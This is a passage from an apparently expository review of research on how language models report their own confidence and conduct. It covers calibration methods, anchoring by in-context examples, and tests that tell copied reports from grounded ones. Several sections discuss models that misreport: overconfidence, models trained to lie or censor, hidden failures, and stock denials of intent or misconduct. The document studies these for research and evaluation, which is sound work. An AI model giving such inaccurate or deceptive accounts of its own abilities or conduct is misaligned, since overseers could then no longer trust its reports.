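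| Copy the stored confidence from the run with examples into the run without them | Falls towards 55% | Stays near 85% |
| Block the last token's access to the examples | Stays near 55% | Rises towards 85% |

The results would probably be less clear, because restoring the line-break activations in Gemma recovered only part of its original confidence. The researcher would need to patch several layers and neighbouring tokens, and also swap activations between runs with the same examples to measure how much patching itself disrupts the report.

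Repeating the tests with examples at 75%, 55% and 25% would show whether plausibility matters more at one stage than the other. For instance, believable values might change the model's stored confidence in its answer, while absurd ones might lower only the number it states.

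## Ways of asking that make self-assessments more truthful

A method for improving self-assessments works only if it brings reports closer to the truth. Models are usually overconfident, so most methods lower the figures that models state, but a prompt that cut every report by 20 points would help an overconfident model and harm a well-calibrated one. Similarly, a model that confessed to misconduct after every task would never hide it, but its confessions would be useless for detecting it.

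### Dividing by confidence in rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) propose in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that just asking a model about a claim can make the model more inclined to accept it, especially when the model knows little about the subject. They call this suggestibility. For example, a model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% that he was born in 1990. Bose saw something similar when gpt-oss-120B repeated the anchors for commodities that did not exist.

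To correct for this, the model produces some rival answers and states its confidence in each one separately. The researcher then divides:

corrected confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ total confidence in the answer and its rivals

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its own answer and 0.6 to one rival. The total is 1.5, so the corrected confidence is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. If the total is below 1, the method leaves the confidence unchanged. Dividing by the total in that case would turn scores of 0.2 for the model's answer and 0.1 for the rival into a confidence of 0.67, even though the model may rate both answers as wrong.

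The separate prompts matter because a model given all the candidates together can make its figures add up to 100% by arithmetic. The method also gives less weight to alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. Without these weights, Qwen3-8B's calibration error on trivia questions rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

The division assumes that suggestibility inflates confidence in an answer and its rivals by about the same factor. That factor can differ between questions, so the correction can change how answers rank by confidence as well as the average confidence. In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong, so dividing by the total should generally lower its confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

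The table shows the results before and after the division. The first four models answered trivia questions, and the last two answered the harder SimpleQA questions.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 → 0.171 | 0.817 → 0.853 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 → 0.084 | 0.720 → 0.806 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 → 0.168 | 0.826 → 0.845 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 → 0.218 | 0.702 → 0.791 |
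| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 → 0.164 | 0.644 → 0.729 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 → 0.105 | 0.617 → 0.662 |

Both measures improved for every model. The full method also averages the corrected figure with the share of sampled answers that agree. Averaging usually helped further, but it raised Qwen3-1.7B's calibration error to 0.177.

However, the confidence in the table is the probability the models gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was right. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version of the correction that uses only written percentages, for users who can't see token probabilities. For GPT-4.1, this version was better calibrated than asking for several guesses and their confidence in a single prompt (calibration error of 0.213 versus 0.338), but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.607 versus 0.632).

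Dividing might also cancel some of the effect of in-context examples, though nobody has tested this. It removes any distortion that scales all the reports equally. If the examples multiplied every figure by 0.8, the 0.9 and 0.6 would become 0.72 and 0.48, and the corrected confidence would still be 0.6. But if the model copied 55% from the examples for both answers, the corrected confidence would be 0.5 simply because there are two candidates, and dividing couldn't recover how the model's confidence in them differed.

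### Presenting the answer as the user's

A simpler method is to change who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how confident they were in each of the four options for multiple-choice questions, presenting each option either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

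Confidence stated as a percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3-30B. It was 11 points for GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study.

Presenting the answers as the user's also lowered the average calibration error by 0.18. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one option in four was right, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. More convincingly, the error also fell by 0.06 to 0.15 on three other sets of questions, including maths problems with no answer options. The Brier score improved too, but it combines calibration with discrimination, so a general drop in confidence could explain much of the gain.

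The models remained overconfident. Their confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% for the models' own answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. Dividing each confidence by the total might correct some of the remaining overconfidence, but the study did not combine the two methods.

If the models simply tended to flatter the user, they should have reported more confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more closely than correctness, and may explain why Xu and colleagues got lower estimates by asking before the model had answered. But part of the gap may come from a slight difference in wording, since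 one prompt referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

### Examples from the model's own record

A true record of a model's successes and failures gives it information about its abilities, unlike an arbitrary 55% in a worked example. Blandfort and Pawar found that such records made models' predictions of their own behaviour somewhat more accurate.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from their past results. They offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, each for a short Python program. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It earned $1 if it succeeded, lost $1 if it failed and got nothing if it declined. All the earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in the prompt. They chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each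 one, and ran 512 sequences of nine contracts.

Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and earned much more over successive contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract. All of these models are now old, and the researchers tested them with reasoning turned off.

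The record mainly helped models decide how many contracts to accept. Their AUROC usually rose only slightly, and it fell for several smaller models. A model can earn more without getting better at ranking tasks. For example, a model that can do 50 of 100 tasks breaks even if it accepts them all, but earns $10 if it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about and succeeds at 30.

Seeing its own work is not enough if a model doesn't learn how the work turned out. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of a long software task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

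Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, turned the idea into a calibration method. A model answers 50 multiple-choice questions, states its confidence and receives a score for each. The researchers then put the whole record in the prompt for new questions, along with running totals and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT". The table compares the results of using this record with those of telling the model to think step by step, averaged over four models and three sets of questions.

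| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

The record lowered the calibration error by about 0.03, with or without the instruction. Most of the improvement came from the instruction, which also made many more answers correct. On its own, the record raised average discrimination (AUROC), although AUROC fell for two of the four models, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B. The record lowered the average when combined with the instruction.

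The scoring system was meant to reward honesty. A model that stated 90% confidence gained 55 points if it was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. A model that was right 70% of the time would average between 12 and 13 points per question by stating 90%, but about 19 by stating 70%. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler system with equal gains and losses, under which the same model would score best by always stating the highest confidence allowed. The simpler system therefore does not reward honesty, although they describe it as doing so. Yet in tests with two models, the choice of system changed the calibration error by only about 0.01, so the incentive probably mattered little. The models may have responded instead to the record of their mistakes or to the word "OVERCONFIDENT", which resembles an instruction to be cautious.

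Testing a model with a false record would help separate these explanations. If an invented history of failures lowered its confidence as much as a true one, the model would be following whatever history it was given, and the improvement would depend on the researcher supplying a true one. Neither study's main experiments included this comparison.

A separate predictor can learn from a model's record in the model's place. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes one trained on records of past answers. On models from families it had not seen in training, it did better than predictors trained specifically on those models. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models had no advantage when the record was their own.

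Examples can also demonstrate honesty without containing any self-assessment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models whose training makes them censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They put 16 of each model's own answers to unrelated questions in its prompt, after checking that the answers were true. This was among the most reliable methods they tried for making the models answer 90 censored questions more truthfully. Adding more examples did not necessarily help, and no method eliminated false answers. The study measured honesty about facts, so it can't show that truthful examples would make a model more honest about itself.

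### Training models to state better confidence

Training can improve self-assessments without putting any figures in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A typical reward for confidence subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer therefore reduces the reward by 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%.

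However, the model can learn only from the confidence figures it outputs. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They also proved that, in a simplified version of this training, the push towards or away from a figure is at most proportional to how often the model outputs it. A model that almost never outputs 20% therefore has little chance to learn when 20% would be right.

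Training Qwen3-8B in this way improved its calibration but not its AUROC. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had mostly learned to choose among the same few high confidence values.

They widen the range of confidence levels the model states before reinforcement learning begins. They collect 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It learns to state low confidence in wrong answers, but it doesn't train on the reasoning that led to them. Across 16 sets of test questions, this first stage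 improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

Another approach bases the confidence targets on the model's activations. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to use a model's activations just before it answered to predict whether the answer would be right. They replaced the confidence stated in the model's sampled responses with the probe's estimates, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. In one response, the model had said with 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The researchers changed the 85 to 66 and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

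For Qwen3-14B, this reduced calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia like that used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual questions. The probe was much better at predicting which questions the model could answer than at choosing between the model's answers to a single question, where its AUROC was only 0.65.

These reports come closer to an internal signal of correctness, but that does not prove they are grounded. The fine-tuned model could be well calibrated because it uses a similar signal in its own activations, or because it has learned which kinds of question call for low confidence.

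### Training models to admit failure

Even models that had the same training can differ greatly in how candidly they report failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) gave small models puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The models had already learned to report failed attempts, but later reinforcement learning rewarded only correct solutions.

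The researchers repeated this training 20 times with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted from 26% to 90% of their failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects tiny rounding errors, made the admission rate vary from 19% to 85%. Rates also varied widely in eight runs with a 32-billion-parameter model that reported failures only because it was instructed to in its prompt.

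Formatting had a surprisingly large effect. The training examples had a paragraph break before each admission, and inserting that break after a failed attempt made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make them more consistent, while supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. In this setting, a cue to start the familiar report seems to have mattered more than evidence of failure.

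Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. This made the small models somewhat worse at the puzzles, though 7-billion-parameter models improved slightly. A developer who finds one version of a model candid should therefore test the next version too, even if its other abilities have hardly changed.

OpenAI's confession training, by contrast, rewards a model for describing its own conduct accurately. OpenAI's researchers reported modest improvements, but the model already confessed fairly well, and they found no deliberate omissions before or after the training. The training may therefore have made the model's accounts more thorough rather than more honest.

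Anthropic researchers had stronger evidence of a change in honesty, because some of their test models had been lying. Training models to admit earlier deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% in five other tests, three of which used models trained to lie. Casademunt and colleagues found that similar training data on unrelated topics also made their censored models more truthful.

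### Choosing, balancing or omitting examples

If an example's only purpose is to show the format, it is safer to describe the format in words. Leaving out the example should do little harm, since Yang and colleagues' three worked examples barely changed the quality of models' confidence reports. Very small models may still need an example, as Ferdous found with Qwen2-VL-2B. An example with a blank in place of the number might show them the format without suggesting a value, but this is untested.

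When examples need confidence scores, those scores should vary. Zhang and colleagues found that giving every example the same score made the models' own scores cluster. It is less clear whether varied scores make reports more accurate. They should at least be high for easy questions and low for hard ones, because random scores would suggest that confidence is unrelated to difficulty.

Even a balanced set of examples could lower the confidence reported by a model that is right 90% of the time, because examples at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% average only 50%. The balanced targets that Wang and colleagues used in training avoid this problem because each one reflects how often the model was right.

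The best-supported examples are true records that include the results. The record should be a random sample of tasks like the ones ahead. If a model is right 80% of the time and a developer shows it five successes and five failures, the record wrongly suggests a 50% success rate, though no study here tested the effect of such a balanced selection. A short record may be enough. In Fang and colleagues' tests with two models, 10 rounds often worked about as well as 50, and 100 rounds made Llama 3.1 8B's calibration worse on one set of questions.

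Invented example answers are hard to justify for reports of intent or misconduct, because nobody can check whether they make the reports more accurate. A true record also works poorly if the behaviour is rare, because a short sample will usually contain none of it. Stating the rate would be more accurate, but its effect on self-reports is untested, and Li and colleagues' coin-flip experiments suggest that models may weigh a summary differently from the individual cases.

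## Tests for reports that only copy the format of the examples

Most people who use a model can't patch its activations to find out where a report came from, but they can change the prompt and check whether the report changes as it would if the model were copying the examples. The tests below detect different kinds of copying, so a model can pass one and fail another.

### Vary the values in the examples

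The simplest test is to ask the same questions after examples with low values and again after examples with high values. The slope of the reports against the example values is the anchoring index, calculated with averages instead of medians.

The slope measures how much the examples affect the reports, but not whether the reports are still useful. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. A researcher shows them examples that report 30%, then examples that report 90%. The copying model repeats the example's figure every time. The steady and rescaling models each give a higher figure on 60 questions and get 48 of those right. They give a lower figure on the other 40 and get 12 of those right.

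| Model | After 30% examples | After 90% examples | Slope | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 30% on everything | 90% on everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 30, then 30 |
| Steady | 79% or 29% | 82% or 32% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1, then 2 |
| Rescaling | 45% or 25% | 95% or 70% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 23, then 25 |

The rescaling model's reported confidence shifts almost as far as the copying model's, and its calibration is nearly as bad. It still ranks its answers exactly as well as the steady model, though, so only its use of the scale has changed. Someone who marked a sample of its answers could work out that those it rates "45%" after low examples are right about 80% of the time, but no such conversion would help with the copying model.

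The stated confidence of Ferdous's small vision model was almost constant. Ferdous fitted a standard correction to it using clear photographs, which cut the calibration error on those photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest photographs, the same correction raised the error from 0.650 to 0.756, because rescaling an almost constant value can't add information about which answers are wrong.

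An AUROC of 0.5 is evidence of copying only if the model ranks its answers better without the examples. Rewording the question can change individual reports by several points, so a small slope means little unless it comes from many questions.

### Shuffle which example gets which value

Both the order of the values and the questions they are paired with may matter. To test the pairing, a researcher keeps the example questions in place and moves the values between them. In one version, an easy question about the capital of France gets 95% and a hard one about an obscure battle gets 35%, and the other version swaps the two values.

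One test swaps the confidence values in the examples, so that hard questions are paired with high confidence and easy questions with low confidence. If the model then reports more confidence on hard questions than on easy ones, it has learned the pairing from the examples. If it still reports more confidence on easy questions, that ranking comes from somewhere else, possibly from its own assessment. If every report follows the last value in the prompt, the model is copying by position.

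Older models did copy by position. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. When three positive examples came before one negative example, it labelled nearly 90% of the new reviews negative. For one set of examples, changing only the order raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. On questions about facts, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have, and it repeated the last one most often.

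Nobody has shown that current models do this with confidence figures. But a researcher who shuffles the values should also reorder whole examples, keeping each value with its question, to separate the effect of pairing from the effect of position.

### Change the scale

A model that draws on its own assessment should be able to express it on any scale. If the examples use percentages and the real question asks for a number from 0 to 20, an assessment of 80% should become 16. A report of 55 would be copying the examples' format.

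Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, changed the scale for six models without giving any examples, and the models adapted poorly. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of reports fell clearly outside the range, depending on the model, and most reports were still multiples of five. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models stayed near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4% of the 0 to 100 scale, but only 7.2% of the 60 to 100 scale. If the model had converted its usual reports to the new scale, that share would have stayed the same.

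An out-of-range report can therefore come from habit as well as from the examples, so a researcher also has to run the test without examples. Passing is also weak evidence, because a model could still copy 55% from the examples by converting it to 11 on the new scale.

The choice of scale also affects the quality of the reports. Dai and Wang measured the information in a model's confidence as a fraction of what its accuracy would allow. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised this fraction from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B. A researcher who compares two scales should therefore expect some difference even if the examples have no effect.

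### Ask about an empty question

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues also introduced a way to measure how a prompt alone affects a model's answers. After two labelled reviews, they gave GPT-3 "N/A" in place of a third. With nothing to judge, it should have given each label 50%, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability on real reviews by its probability on "N/A", and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A review that scored 68% positive and 32% negative would become 57% positive and 43% negative. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They called it contextual calibration, using "calibration" to mean correcting a bias, as in zeroing a scale, rather than matching confidence to accuracy.

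To adapt this test to stated confidence, a researcher can keep the examples and replace the question and answer with "N/A". If the model states the same confidence for "N/A" as for the real questions, its reports don't depend on the real questions. If its confidence for "N/A" follows the examples but it still gives different figures for the real questions, the examples have shifted its baseline, as in the rescaling model.

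An empty question has no correct confidence, so a model could sensibly report zero or refuse to answer. A model may also not treat "N/A" as empty. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that when a task asked whether one text followed from another, models given "N/A" for both tended to say yes, probably because the two texts matched. A model might likewise be very confident that "N/A" is the answer to "N/A". It is safer to try several kinds of empty input and compare the reported confidence with that for real questions than to expect a particular number.

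*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) blocked two vision-language models' access to growing shares of the reasoning they had just written. Their stated confidence fell modestly as the blocked share rose to 75%, then went back up when they could see none of their reasoning. The models seem to have made little use of it when stating confidence, though they could still have judged the question and the image directly.

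### Compare the report with later behaviour

Suppose examples lower a model's stated confidence from 85% to 55%. The researcher lets the model decline to answer, with the examples still in the prompt. If it declines no more often than it does without the examples, they probably changed only the number, but if it declines more often, they changed its behaviour too. Only a new conversation without the examples can show whether the lower figure describes how the model normally acts.

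*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparisons of this kind. Its nine tasks include predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer and how often the model's code would use a certain feature. The researchers run the model to see what it does and ask for its prediction separately.

One question asked for the combined weight of two people, which is 623 pounds. An edited version added a note that one person's recorded weight was a pound less than the rest of the question implied. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10, although both had predicted they would ignore the note. Researchers who want to know whether examples influenced a model therefore need to vary the examples rather than rely on the model's own account.

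The benchmark's main measure, skill, is the model's score minus the score of a simple predictor that knows only the model's overall tendencies. If a model's answer changes in 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95, so a model that also always predicts this has a skill of 0. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147, where the maximum is 1.

Even this average skill score may be too high, because the simple predictor scores zero by definition on two of the nine tasks, so any success on them counts as skill. Those tasks are predicting the full output and proposing an edit that would change the answer. Zeng and colleagues give the full breakdown for three smaller models before training. Without the two tasks, average skill falls from 0.108 to −0.01 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.080 to −0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B and from −0.007 to −0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three models did worse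 than the simple predictor when asked to recall the confidence they had stated in an earlier conversation.

However, a negative score doesn't prove that a report is uninformative, because for numerical reports the simple predictor uses the true average, which the model has to estimate. On this measure, the invented rescaling model would score about −0.01 after low examples and −0.02 after high ones, although it ranks its answers well. The steady model would score about 0.06.

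Reinforcement learning raised the three models' scores on the self-report test, partly by teaching them to reply in the required format. Better self-reports accounted for 88% of the improvement in Qwen3-8B, 45% in Llama and 38% in GPT-OSS-20B.

### Ask whether another model predicts the behaviour as well

A model's report about its own behaviour need not draw on anything private if a second model can predict that behaviour just as well from the same information. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test for introspection. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as whether a number would be even or what the second character would be. They then trained other models on the same facts about the first models and compared the two sets of predictions on new tasks.

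Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model beat the other at predicting itself, so the advantage can't come from one model being stronger. More training examples didn't close the gap.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. This is the kind of result to expect from grounded reports, because the predictions followed a change that nobody had described to the model.

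The models' ability to predict their own behaviour was narrow. Before the training in self-prediction, they did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Even afterwards, they failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in to a user's doubts, which is probably the more relevant task for a safety evaluator. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting its own behaviour on this task, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama's.

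*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that only this sort of advantage should count as introspection. It responds to Comșa and Shanahan, who had asked Gemini to write a sentence and judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. Comșa and Shanahan accepted a correct answer as minimal introspection, because the temperature affects the text and the text affects the report. Song and colleagues compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that anyone else could have read, and announces a fever. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

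The experiments used four GPT and Gemini models. When prompted for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, and when prompted for a factual one, they nearly always reported a low temperature, regardless of the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

This is good evidence that wording can drive a self-report, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. It affects how the program picks a word after the model has computed the probabilities, so its effect is available to the model only in the finished text. Confidence is different because the model computes at least part of it internally.

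The evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting whether its own answers are right is weak. *Generalized Correctness Models* found that Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama did. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out that such comparisons can hide private knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right. The three models they studied agreed on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a predictor built on one model's activations works fairly well for another.

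On questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the outside predictor for factual questions and none for maths. Choosing only these questions also puts the outside predictor at a disadvantage, because any sign that its own model succeeded is now a sign that the other model failed. This makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, although the same disadvantage didn't create a gap in maths.

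Other results are mixed. Zeng and colleagues found that a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were each better at predicting themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

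If a model's report follows in-context examples, the second model should be given the same examples. If the second model is equally accurate, the first model's report may still be grounded, because a report can be based on the model's own state and contain only what an outsider could infer. But the report's accuracy is then not evidence that it was based on that state.

### Why a stable report may not be honest

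A low slope is not enough to pass, because a model that reports 95% for every answer would have a slope of exactly 0 and an AUROC of only 0.5. The steady model had a low slope, and its reports also separated right answers from wrong ones. Extreme examples will not shift a trained stock answer like 95%, just as they will not shift rehearsed answers about welfare.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) found that other speakers' assertions could lead models to abandon correct answers, but that no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some stability is reasonable, since a persuaded model may be just as sure of its new answer. But a user who saw only the confidence figure wouldn't know that the answer had changed.

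For reports of intent, more extreme examples can't distinguish a true denial from a trained one. A better test is to change the model's behaviour through training, as Binder and colleagues did, or to inject a concept into its activations. A grounded report should change accordingly, even if the examples don't affect it. Neither the examples nor the intervention will change a stock answer.

### Why a report that moves may be learning

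A high slope isn't always a failure either. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) proposes a method that depends on the model changing its stated confidence in response to its record. Like *REHEARSE*, it puts the model's own record in the prompt, but it selects similar tasks and adds a lesson from each. The model names any recurring mistake and then states its confidence again. The method averages the new figure with a statistical estimate from the same records. If the record shows several confident failures, a model that still reports 95% confidence has failed to take them into account.

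One way to tell learning from copying is to check how the model's reported confidence changes in each subject. Suppose the examples show a model failing at geography and succeeding at chemistry, with an average confidence of 55%. A model that has learned from them should become less confident about geography and stay about as confident about chemistry. A model that copies the average will report 55% on both. The researcher can then swap the subjects, so that the examples show failures in chemistry instead. If confidence now drops in chemistry rather than geography, the model is using the results shown for each subject.
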